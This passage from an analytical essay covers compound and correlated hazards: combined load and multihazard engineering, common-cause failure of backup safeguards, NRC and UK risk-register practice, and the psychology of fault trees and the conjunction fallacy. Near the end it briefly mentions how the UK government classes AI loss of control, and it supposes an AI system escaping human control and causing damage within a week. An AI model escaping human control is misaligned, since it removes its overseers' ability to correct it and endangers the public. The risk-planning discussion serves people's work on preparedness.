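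The size of the effect depends on the delays assumed. When Wen and Pearce gave the two loads different average delays and made the delays more regular, the overlap rate fell from about 10 in a century to about 4. Their formulas agreed well with computer simulations, but they didn't test them against records of real storms. The 500-fold increase therefore shows how badly an assumption of independence can fail, but it isn't an estimate for any actual platform.

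They also found that connections within a single load, as when earthquakes come in clusters or long storms tend to be strong, had only a moderate effect. An engineer who studies wind alone can therefore treat successive storms as independent without much harm, and may come to trust that assumption. But treating wind and waves as independent of each other could give a result that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

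### Either hazard, or both

Engineers can underestimate the total risk from two hazards even when they are right to ignore the chance of both striking together. Duthinh and Simiu (2010), in *Safety of Structures in Strong Winds and Earthquakes*, examined the ASCE rule that designers check a building against wind and earthquakes separately, then use the more demanding result. They found that where both hazards are significant, the risk that a building exceeds its design limits can be up to twice as high as where one hazard dominates.

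This has nothing to do with a storm and an earthquake happening together. Suppose wind has a 1-in-500 chance each year of pushing a building past its limit, and so do earthquakes. The chance that at least one of them does so is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
= 0.002 + 0.002 − 0.000004
= 0.003996

The last term is the chance of both happening in the same year, and it barely affects the answer. The risk nearly doubles, from about 10% to about 18% over 50 years, because the building can fail in two ways.

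*Double Jeopardy*, an article from NIST, the US standards institute where both researchers worked, uses South Carolina as an example of a place with both hazards. In it, Simiu compares the building to a motorcycle racer who takes a second job as a high-wire performer. The racer is unlikely to have both kinds of accident at once, but an insurer would still charge more to cover both jobs.

The risk can at most double, and it does so only if the two hazards are about equally dangerous to the building. If earthquakes were a tenth as likely as wind to push the building past its limit, they would raise the total risk by only 10%.

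A building can exceed its design limit without collapsing. Crosti, Duthinh and Simiu (2011) explain in *Risk Consistency and Synergy in Multihazard Design* that engineers expect a strong earthquake to bend parts of a building permanently, but set the limit for wind at the point where the first permanent bend forms. Duthinh and Simiu maintain that their conclusion holds even though the limits differ. It does hold for how often a building exceeds a limit, but the number of people hurt may differ greatly from one such event to another.

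To compare wind and earthquakes fairly, Crosti and her colleagues measured how far each would make a 10-storey steel-framed building sway. One of the three frames they tried had beams that narrow near their ends, a design engineers developed after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California so that beams would bend before their connections snapped. NIST notes that the narrowed beams can help a building stay within its earthquake limits, but they didn't reduce the risk of damage from wind alone or from wind and earthquakes together.

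Duthinh and Simiu proposed changing the standard so that buildings in places with both hazards would be no riskier than those in places with one. In the example above, designers would have to halve the risk from each hazard, to about 1 in 1,000 a year.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers also rely on independence when they install backups. Suppose a plant has three safeguards against the same accident, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together

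0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three, such as a flood in the room they share. The flood accounts for a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001. The other failures are still independent, and each safeguard has them 0.009 of the time:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001

All three now fail about once in a thousand times, although each one is exactly as reliable as before. More generally, if p is the chance that one safeguard fails, n is the number of safeguards and β is the share of failures that come from the common cause, then

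P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term. A fourth safeguard in the same room would leave the chance of total failure at about one in a thousand. Putting it upstairs, out of the flood's reach, would lower the chance to about one in 100,000. The location of backups matters more than their number, as the flooded generators at Fukushima showed.

The common cause can be rare and still produce most joint failures. If it accounted for only 1% of each safeguard's failures, all three would fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. It would have to account for fewer than 1 in 10,000 of each safeguard's failures to produce fewer joint failures than chance does.

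Testing the safeguards one at a time won't reveal whether they tend to fail together, since each fails 1 time in 100 either way. To be 95% confident that all three fail together less than once in 1,000 times, engineers would need about 3,000 tests of the whole set without a joint failure. The tests would also have to include the conditions that could defeat all three, because tests in a dry room can't show what happens in the flood. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that share a weakness.

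### What dependence does to the average loss

It might seem that dependence must always raise the total risk, but for average losses this is not so. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out, the expected total of several losses always equals the sum of their separate expected values:

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

Here L stands for a loss and E for its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The losses don't have to be independent, but they have to be in the same units, cover the same period and not count anything twice.

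Suppose two towns each have a 1% chance a year of a flood that costs $100 million. If the towns are on unrelated rivers, the floods are independent. If they share a river, assume they always flood together.

| | Unrelated rivers | Same river |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of at least one flood in a year | 1.99% | 1% |
| Chance of a $200 million year | 0.01% | 1% |

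When the towns are on the same river, they have about half as many bad years, but each one is twice as bad. The difference might not matter to a national government that pays for floods everywhere. It would matter to a local relief fund with $150 million, because the fund is 100 times as likely to run out in a given year. Wen and Pearce found a similar pattern when they let the strengths of two loads rise and fall together. The total load on a structure became less likely to exceed moderate levels during the structure's lifetime, but much more likely to exceed very high ones.

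So far, each flood has cost the same whether or not the other town flooded. If the towns share one repair crew, though, the delay when both flood adds $100 million to the bill. On unrelated rivers, this raises the average loss only from $2 million to $2.01 million, because the towns so rarely flood in the same year. On the same river, the average loss rises to $3 million.

This is a true interaction, because the losses have changed. The identity still holds, but only if the planner's figure for each town includes the effects of the other town's floods. A planner who studied each town alone would estimate the total at $2 million, which is a third too low. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about separate studies of different dangers, whose averages still add up but may be the wrong ones to use.

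The identity applies only to average losses. If "risk" means the probability of a particular catastrophe, such as the relief fund running out, the planner has to calculate that probability separately. It can rise a hundredfold while the average loss stays the same.

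## Do planners really leave combinations out?

Engineers have written many combinations of hazards into their design rules, so it is wrong to say that planners in general leave them out. The claim is more accurate for national risk registers, because governments usually assign each danger to a different department. Nuclear regulation falls between the two. After Fukushima, American regulators identified an important combination, kept the question open for more than four years, and then closed it without new rules.

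### Combinations in engineering rules

The easiest combinations to plan for are within one field, such as weather. An ice storm coats cables and masts, and the thicker they get, the harder the wind pushes on them. When US designers combine ice and wind loads, they use the gusts they expect during an ice storm, which are weaker than the strongest wind the structure must withstand without ice.

The American Nuclear Society's 1992 standard for floods at reactor sites combines more conditions than that. The engineer starts with the probable maximum precipitation, then adds a second, smaller storm before or after it and waves from a wind that blows about once every two years.

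The same standard also covers combinations of hazards from different fields. An earthquake could break a dam upstream of a reactor while the river is already high, so the engineer checks a severe earthquake together with a 25-year flood, and a milder earthquake together with a larger flood, up to the 500-year level. This resembles Turkstra's rule because each check pairs one load near its peak with a lower level of the other. These checks require a seismologist and a hydrologist to work together, the kind of cooperation that planners supposedly avoid.

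The international design standard for wind turbines, IEC 61400-1, requires designers to combine the load from a 475-year earthquake with the load on a working turbine. A turbine runs on most days, so an earthquake will probably strike while the blades are turning. The shaking may also set off an emergency stop, which strains the tower. The designer has to add the earthquake load to either the load from such a stop or the average load in normal operation, whichever is higher.

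In all these rules, the engineers know what connects the hazards. One storm brings both ice and wind, an earthquake breaks a dam, or one of the "hazards" is the machine's normal operation. When they know of no connection, as with hurricanes and earthquakes, they usually check each hazard separately.

Engineering rules have a different limit: they protect one structure at a time. According to Logan (2026), engineering risk assessment has traditionally focused on direct impacts to individual assets or systems. A reactor's designer considers the dam upstream because its water could reach the reactor. Few people have the same reason to work out what would happen to a town that lost its dam, hospital and only bridge in one night.

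### Earthquake fires at American reactors

Under the NRC's fire guidance, designers long did not have to assume a worst-case fire at the same time as the most severe natural events. That is reasonable if the two are unrelated. But an earthquake can start a fire by breaking an oil line, or flood a room by cracking a water tank. In 2007, an earthquake started a transformer fire at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant.

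In July 2011, the task force that the NRC set up after Fukushima recommended that the agency evaluate whether plants should be better able to prevent or limit fires and floods caused by earthquakes (Recommendation 3). The task force marked this for long-term evaluation, and in October the NRC staff placed it in the lowest of three priority tiers (NRC, 2011).

According to the NRC's *Proposed Plans for Resolving Open Fukushima Tier 2 and 3 Recommendations* (2015), Tier 1 was for improvements that were expected to add the most safety soonest and that the agency had the staff and skills to start at once. Tier 3 was for matters that needed more study, or that had to wait for other work or for scarce specialists. These criteria are sensible, but they tend to push combinations down the list. The agency can order a plant to install a better gauge straight away, but before it can act on fires caused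 by earthquakes, somebody has to work out how often an earthquake would start a dangerous one.

The agency's commissioners did raise the priority of that first step. In December 2011 they told the staff to start work under Tier 1 on a method for estimating the risk, while the wider evaluation stayed in Tier 3, according to the NRC's *Status Update on Other than Tier 1 Activities*.

In October 2015 the staff proposed closing Recommendation 3 immediately, with no further assessment or outside consultation. They set aside a fifth of one person's working year to finish it off, out of 5.4 person-years for all the recommendations still open. The slides that the staff prepared that November, published as NRC (2015), give the reasons:

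- existing NRC requirements were already robust;
- the Tier 1 improvements would reduce the risk;
- the staff had a draft study of whether the new risk-estimation method was feasible.

They concluded that additional safety enhancements were "not necessary". The commissioners approved the closure on February 8, 2016, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-15-0137*.

There is a good case for the decision. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to prepare to maintain key safety functions after events worse than their design basis. It also had plants inspected for weaknesses to earthquakes and floods, and had their hazards recalculated. An emergency pump is useful whether a fire, a flood or the earthquake itself has disabled the normal one. The agency must also justify any new requirement for an existing plant, and its staff looked for a "substantial safety improvement" and found none.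 According to a review of the closure plans published by the NRC, requiring no further action did not mean that nobody had acted.

The staff's reasons are weak because they are so general that they would apply to almost any accident. For another Tier 3 question, whether plants should move spent fuel out of cooling pools sooner, the staff did a more specific analysis. In a project from 2011 to 2013, they modelled a severe earthquake at a reference plant and estimated the consequences with fuller and emptier pools. They concluded that the benefit was too small to justify the cost. The slides on earthquake fires cite no such estimate. The NRC could not require an improvement without evidence that it would be substantial, and the tool for producing that evidence had only reached a draft feasibility study.

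The agency named the combination, considered it and gave reasons for closing Recommendation 3, so this was a decision rather than an oversight. But it was less well supported than the decision on spent fuel, because it depends on crews being able to reach and use the emergency equipment when the earthquake has also started a fire, and whether they could is in question.

### One worst case per risk

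Britain's classified National Security Risk Assessment covers the most serious emergencies that could strike in the next two to five years, and the National Risk Register is its public version. A department or other government body owns each risk and prepares a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. The *National Risk Register 2025* defines this scenario as the "worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk", once the owner has discounted highly unlikely variations. Owners can easily discount bad timing as one of these variations, much as the ShakeOut planners did when they chose a day without Santa Ana winds.

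Each scenario can still include a chain of consequences. In the 2026 river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The 2025 list also includes the simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile communications, which is already a kind of compound failure. But the scenarios usually lack a second emergency from elsewhere on the list.

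Rarity alone can't explain this. A government document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published gives the usual threshold for including a risk as a yearly probability of at least 1 in 100,000. Some combinations pass that easily. The government puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years. Take 10%, or about 2% a year, and suppose that the pandemic strains hospitals for two years. Suppose also that a severe two-week cold spell is equally likely. If the two are unrelated, they overlap about

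0.02 × 0.02 × (2 + 0.04) ≈ 0.0008

times a year, or once in 1,200 years. That is about 80 times the threshold. The length of the pandemic accounts for nearly all of this, and a hospital that is already full would have trouble with the patients a cold spell normally brings.

The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that planners had not adequately considered how risks are connected, or the "domino effect" by which one emergency leads to others. It recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and, among other things, fully analyse how the combined impacts of different risks could complicate or worsen an emergency.

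The Inquiry was therefore asking for two separate but easily confused improvements. One is to consider several versions of the same risk, such as a pandemic that spreads by touch as well as one that spreads through the air. The other is to consider different risks together. A government could do the first thoroughly and still leave out a pandemic during a power cut.

### What changed after the Inquiry

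The government responded in January 2025 and reported on its progress that July. It promised to expand the risk assessment to cover "drivers and risk interdependencies" (UK government, 2025). Officials had begun using a digital version of the assessment that lets them analyse connections between risks. They had also checked existing response plans against cascading impacts to look for gaps. A review of the assessment's method was due to start late in 2025.

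A year later the review was still under way. UK government (2026) says that the review will "consider multiple risk-scenarios" and that officials will start applying the lessons in 2027. The quoted phrase could refer to either of the Inquiry's improvements, but the 2025 update described the review as a way to give more prominence to "risk variations and additional scenarios", which sounds more like the first.

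In March 2026 an MP asked whether Britain was ready for extreme weather, a cyberattack and a supply-chain crisis at the same time. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked and compounding risks at every update. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, said that risk owners "must" show how chronic risks interact with emergencies. Chronic risks are slow-moving problems, such as climate change, that the government assesses separately. So a department has to consider how climate change would worsen a flood, but it is only encouraged to consider a flood during a cyberattack.

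The published registers have changed only modestly. In January 2025 the government listed 89 risks with a reasonable worst case for each. It gave some examples of interaction, including another in which a chronic risk makes an emergency worse. In that example, a pandemic causes more deaths because antibiotics no longer work against the bacterial infections that follow.

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on July 14, 2026. The accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 standalone risks and "8 linked scenarios". Each linked scenario seems to be an extra version of one risk, like the separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water flooding, rather than a combination of different risks. In the guide's chart, 13 entries have letters as well as numbers, and they share five numbers, so there are eight more entries than numbers,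 which matches the number of linked scenarios.

The guide does cover cascades. The government warns that a national power cut could set off a rapid "domino effect" across water, communications and transport, and says it has learned from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. It also advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at once. This is good advice, but it leaves much of the work on simultaneous emergencies to organisations that each see only part of the problem.

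*UK risk register digest*, in the trade magazine Professional Security, called it disappointing that an earlier edition used the word "cascading" only twice. Counting a word is a crude test, because the government can describe a cascade without using the term, as it does for the power cut, or use the term without analysing anything.

The UK Health Security Agency's first health security risk assessment, published in 2026, explicitly includes combinations. Six of its seven themes are types of health hazard, such as respiratory or environmental, and the seventh is "combined events". The agency still prepares a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, so planners can include combinations in a single-scenario method by giving each combination its own entry.

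### Where AI appears

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department kept its own register of AI risks, which included loss of control.

The July 2026 guide kept AI in the chronic category. The government said it was monitoring how AI affects the emergencies on the list, for example by making cyberattacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch. The guide also added several digital emergencies, including a cyberattack on water infrastructure, disruption to data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure" based partly on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. It did not describe any of these new entries as a failure of an AI system.

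This arrangement handles interactions between chronic risks and emergencies fairly well. Risk owners must show how chronic risks make emergencies worse, so the owner of the cyberattack risk has to think about attackers who use AI. The arrangement handles a sudden AI failure less well. The government defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, but an AI system that escaped human control might do its damage in a week. That scenario is in the science department's register, while the power cut or cyberattack that might accompany it is in another. Officials may compare the two in private, but the published method doesn't require them to.

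### Who owns a combination?

Planners in every field know that disasters can coincide. The gap in national planning has more to do with how governments divide the work.

Under Britain's lead-department system, the department that deals with a subject day to day also identifies and plans for its risks. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, the health department would look after hospitals, and the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, would coordinate. The government has kept this system since the Inquiry, arguing that departments have the expertise and industry relationships, and that duplicating their work at the centre would cause confusion.

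An energy official who knows the grid's engineers will probably plan better for a blackout than a generalist would. But although the system gives every risk an owner, most pairs of risks have none. If a flood and a cyberattack would be much worse together, the owner of each can reasonably regard the other as someone else's responsibility.

The Cabinet Office and the relevant department now jointly lead planning for emergencies that affect the whole country, such as pandemics and national power cuts. The Cabinet Office has written a central plan for each catastrophic risk. This should help with cascades, because one office can trace the effects of a blackout from the power station to the hospital. It helps less with two catastrophes at once, because each catastrophe still has its own plan.

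Expertise is divided in a similar way. A panel of flood experts can judge a flood scenario but may not know whether a cyberattack scenario is realistic, so its members could reasonably say they aren't qualified to assess the two together. Budgets probably add to the problem. A health department might have to pay for hospital generators whose main benefit is to let the energy department restore the grid in a safer order.

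The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter of cross-cutting analysis, so officials can look across categories when they are assigned to do it. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee asked for more of this in November 2026. *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the announcement of the committee's report, calls for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a single national strategy and regular stress tests that cut across sectors. Such a minister would at least be an obvious person to take responsibility for combinations of risks that nobody else wants to handle.

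### Preparing for consequences instead

Governments have a good argument that they don't need to list combinations of emergencies. Many different emergencies injure people, cut off power or force families from their homes, and a government that can deal with those consequences can respond whatever the cause or combination of causes. The 2025 register presents its entries as a representative sample of possible emergencies. Jarvis made the same argument in March 2026, when he said that flexible, generic capabilities could manage the common consequences of "multiple, concurrent events".

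Assessing every combination of risks quickly becomes unmanageable. The 87 standalone risks on the 2026 list make 3,741 pairs and more than 100,000 groups of three. One official spending a day on each pair would need about 17 years of working days. By contrast, the government has 23 response capabilities to check, and in 2026 it gave a dedicated team the job of red-teaming them for the first time.

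Preparing for consequences also protects against causes that nobody has thought of. A faulty software update caused the July 2024 IT outage. A hospital that had practised working on paper could have coped without knowing anything about the company that issued the update. For the same reason, the approach works for many disasters that coincide or trigger one another. A family made homeless by an earthquake needs much the same shelter as one made homeless by the fire that followed.

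Planning for each emergency separately works less well when two emergencies draw on the same supplies. Suppose a government owns 100 mobile generators, and its flood plan needs 70 while its cold-weather plan needs 60. Each plan passes its own test with generators to spare, but if the flood and the cold arrive together, the country needs 130. If the flood has also ruined 20 generators in a depot by the river, only 80 are left, and the country is 50 short.

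Planners could easily leave combinations out, because Britain assesses its capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst-case scenarios. If officials size a stockpile for the most demanding scenario on the list, it may be ample for any one emergency but much too small for two. A "generic" capability can serve either emergency, but not necessarily both at once.

Sometimes the right response to one consequence makes another worse. People fleeing a flood need a large building to sleep in, but during an epidemic they need to stay apart. Ishibashi warned of a similar conflict between earthquake rescue and radiation. A planner who prepares separately for "displaced people" and "infectious disease" might have enough beds and masks but nowhere safe to put the beds.

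The approach also does little to stop one failure from causing another. A city with enough fire engines may put out the fires after an earthquake, but valves that shut off the gas when the ground shakes would prevent some of those fires from starting. To decide whether the valves are worth buying, planners have to study how earthquakes cause fires, not just how many fire engines the city needs.

Britain's experience with Covid-19 is the best evidence of how far planning for shared consequences can be trusted. Before 2023, the government based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases that spread easily. Some of that preparation was useful, because both influenza and Covid-19 fill hospitals. But the government found the scenario too narrow and has since widened its planning to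 cover five routes by which a disease can spread. If consequences can differ that much between two respiratory diseases, planners should be careful about assuming that a flood and a cyberattack will have the same consequences together as they do apart.

A pilot project may offer a way to correct some of these faults while keeping the approach. The government and the Royal Academy of Engineering have begun to test a method that assesses the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios, alongside their impact. The academy had earlier reviewed the national risk assessment, and its *Building resilience* recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. Planners using such a method could start with a capability, such as the 100 generators, and ask which emergencies would exhaust it. They would have to consider only the combinations that compete for generators or damage them,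 which are far fewer than 3,741.

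## Why people overlook missing scenarios and overrate detailed ones

Even if someone were responsible for every combination of risks, people would still have to notice which combinations a list leaves out and judge how likely they are. Psychologists have found that people make mistakes at both tasks. People give too little weight to whatever a list omits, which would lead planners to neglect compound worst cases. But they also tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it, which could lead planners to take a particular compound worst case too seriously.

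### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, which is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. This tree covered the reasons a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

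Ninety-three students saw the whole tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All of them read a warning in the instructions that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

If a branch is removed from the diagram, the failures it covered belong under "all other problems". Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures there and a combined 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They gave higher estimates for the branches they could see, such as 43% for the battery, compared with 26% from students with the full tree.

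The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a shortened one.

| Who, and which branches were missing | Share put under "all other problems" | Share that belonged there | Portion of the missing failures that people moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
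| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since with the same tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures and the students 16%, though the groups of mechanics were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

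In a second experiment with the car, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. If planners react the same way, a list with gaps will hide some causes of danger and also make the total danger look smaller.

The students may have reasonably assumed that a diagram of car trouble would include the main causes, so anything missing was minor. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* reports an experiment that tested this explanation by varying how credible the cover story was. People had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but this explained none of the bias. Much of the bias came from availability, the tendency to judge things likely when examples come easily to mind. Some came from ambiguity about which causes belonged in which branch. For instance, a corroded battery cable could go under "battery" or "starting system".

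The experiments show that people's estimates depend heavily on how the diagram is drawn. They didn't test whether those estimates were accurate, because the "share that belonged there" comes from the estimates of other people who saw the full tree, not from breakdown records. Even when they saw every branch, the mechanics and students disagreed about the battery.

### Splitting a category

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of A rather than its alternative is

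P(A rather than not-A) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(not-A)]

where s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems.

Suppose a driver feels 30 units of support for "the battery is dead" and 40 for "something else is wrong". The driver judges the chance of a dead battery to be 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%. The driver then considers the alternatives separately and gives the starter 20 units, the fuel system 20, the ignition 15 and anything else 15, for a total of 70. The judged chance of a dead battery falls to 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, although the driver has learned nothing new about the car.

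Psychologists call this kind of splitting "unpacking". Unpacking a possibility usually makes it seem likelier, and unpacking its alternatives makes it seem less likely. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes the reverse, in which people judging one possibility lump all the others into a "residual" that seems weaker than its parts would if judged separately. "All other problems" is a residual of this kind.

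As Koehler, Brenner and Tversky explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, people also generally give a group of separate possibilities a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give each one. The way an author divides a list of dangers into categories could therefore affect which dangers look most likely. A risk register with separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water flooding may make flooding seem more likely than a danger with only one entry.

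Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always make people judge it more likely. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found no general increase, and when they unpacked a category into atypical examples, its judged probability went down. So a planner who tries to show that combinations matter by naming a few strange ones could make the whole category seem less likely.

### An earthquake that causes a flood

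In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Some judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. Others judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people.

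The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high guesses.) Both cannot be right. Any flood that follows a California earthquake is also a flood in North America, and in general a combination can't be likelier than either of its parts:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)
P(A and not B) ≥ 0, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

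Swapping A and B gives the same result for B.

Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

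Each student and forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The essay *Burdensome Details* points out that the forecasters therefore couldn't notice the mistake by comparing versions. Because the groups were separate, it is also unclear which estimate was wrong. Reading about the earthquake may have made the flood too vivid, so that 3.1% was too high. Or the students who read only about a flood may have failed to think of earthquakes, so that 2.2% was too low. That would be much like overlooking a missing branch on the fault tree.

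People do contradict themselves when they see both versions. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% committed the conjunction fallacy by saying that she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Doctors made the same mistake when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms, putting an unusual symptom together with a common one above the unusual symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. They didn't seem to have misread the question, because 60 of the 62 doctors the researchers asked had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

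The wording of a question strongly affects how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Training also helps, at least when people can see both options. In one version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy.

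Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that would produce the error, so, as they acknowledged, their results don't show how common it is in ordinary life. They suspected that the underlying tendency to overrate whatever fits a good story was more common than the obvious contradictions.

### Are compound scenarios just good stories?

These experiments support a serious objection to planning for compound worst cases. Each event a planner adds to a scenario makes it less likely, but may also make it more convincing. Suppose a cascade has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following the one before. Each step is likely, but the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A planner who finds the scenario convincing might spend money preparing for it when preparing for an ordinary flood would have done more good.

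Cascades may be especially persuasive because each event explains the next. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether it was more probable that a "Mr. F." had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. About 58% chose the combination. Only 29% did when the person over 55 was an unrelated "Mr. G.", whose age could not help explain Mr. F.'s heart attack. By the same reasoning, people would be more likely to overestimate the probability of an earthquake that breaks a dam than of an earthquake that coincides with a storm.

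The objection is sound when someone treats one detailed scenario as likely because it makes sense. But it doesn't show that combinations as a whole are rare. Consider a list of six dangers, each with a 2% chance of happening in a given year. They form 15 pairs. Suppose that each pair has a 0.1% chance of happening, and that no year has more than one pair. Then

P(one particular pair) = 0.1%
P(some pair) = 15 × 0.1% = 1.5%
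P(at least one danger) = (6 × 2%) − 1.5% = 10.5%

Each pair is much less likely than either of its dangers, consistent with the conjunction rule, but about one bad year in seven would involve a pair. A planner who ignored everything with less than a 1% chance would reject all 15 pairs one by one, even though the chance that at least one of them will happen is 1.5%. The result depends on how the pairs overlap. If a single common cause always produced all six dangers together, and they never otherwise coincided, all 15 pairs would happen at once, and the chance of any pair happening would be only 0.1%.

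People may underestimate how likely a whole class of scenarios is. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, which it can't be. People seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who gives A a 10% chance and B a 2% chance might settle on 6% for "A or B", when the true figure must be at least 10%. A planner who thinks this way would rate "some combination of failures" less likely with each unlikely combination that comes to mind.

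There is also a detailed story hidden in the single-domain worst case. An earthquake scenario in which everything else is normal sounds simpler than one that includes high winds, but it assumes that the weather is mild, the hospitals have room, the telephones work and no other emergency is under way. Suppose that 20 such conditions matter, that each is normal 95% of the time, and that they are independent. The chance that all of them are normal when the earthquake strikes is

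0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in almost two out of three earthquakes, something would already be wrong. Most of these problems would be too small to matter much, and the chance that everything is normal would be higher if the problems tended to occur together. But "an earthquake on an otherwise normal day" is itself a combination, and people can easily mistake it for the simpler event "an earthquake".

A detailed scenario can also be useful without being likely. The ShakeOut planners gave their earthquake a date and an hour. The chance of that exact event was close to zero, but they used it to represent many possible earthquakes. A compound scenario can represent a class of possible failures in the same way, as long as readers don't confuse the probability of the example with the probability of the whole class.

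### Planners who search for lost people

Unlike students answering questions about cars and bank tellers, professional planners have records and colleagues to consult. One of the closest tests of professionals is Hill (2012), *Cognition in the woods*, a study of 32 men trained to plan searches for people lost in the wilderness. Such planners divide the search area into segments and estimate the chance that the person is in each one. They also assign a probability to "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. That probability rises as searchers cover the segments and find nobody.

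Hill showed each planner a map and described a fictional deer hunter who had gone missing. All of them estimated the chance that the hunter was inside the search area and the chance that he had left it. Half then considered five segments inside the area, while the others considered five routes out of it. Then they all estimated the chances again. Among planners who considered the routes, the average estimate of the chance that he had left rose from 19% to 22%. Among those who considered the segments, it fell from 16% to 14%.

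The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners changed their estimates as support theory predicts. Experience didn't seem to prevent the effect.

Even a small shift in the starting estimate could change a decision. Suppose a search of the area would find the hunter 80% of the time if he were there. If a team started with a 22% chance that he had left, an unsuccessful search would raise that chance to about 59%, and the team might move the search outside the area. If it started with 14%, the chance would rise to only about 45%, and the team might search the same area again.

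Hill writes that when searchers take too long to find someone, the most common reason is that the person left the area and the planners were too slow to extend the search. The US Coast Guard has a similar problem at sea, known as "scenario lock". Hill thinks unpacking may contribute to these delays, but the experiment couldn't show that it does. The planners in the experiment worked alone on an invented case with no correct answer, whereas real planners work in teams and revise their estimates as clues come in.

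These researchers removed whole branches from a fault tree or asked people to judge combinations that somebody had already thought of. None of them asked people to find a missing combination. A mechanic who would notice at once that a diagram had no battery branch might still miss two faults that are harmless separately but stop the car together.

Slovic and colleagues have only anecdotes about combinations that experts missed. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. In the first case the failures had a common cause, and in the second one failure triggered another. Engineers had the knowledge to see both connections beforehand.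 But the researchers chose these cases because engineers had missed something, so we can't tell from them how often engineers find such connections in time.

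## How lists of AI catastrophe scenarios are built

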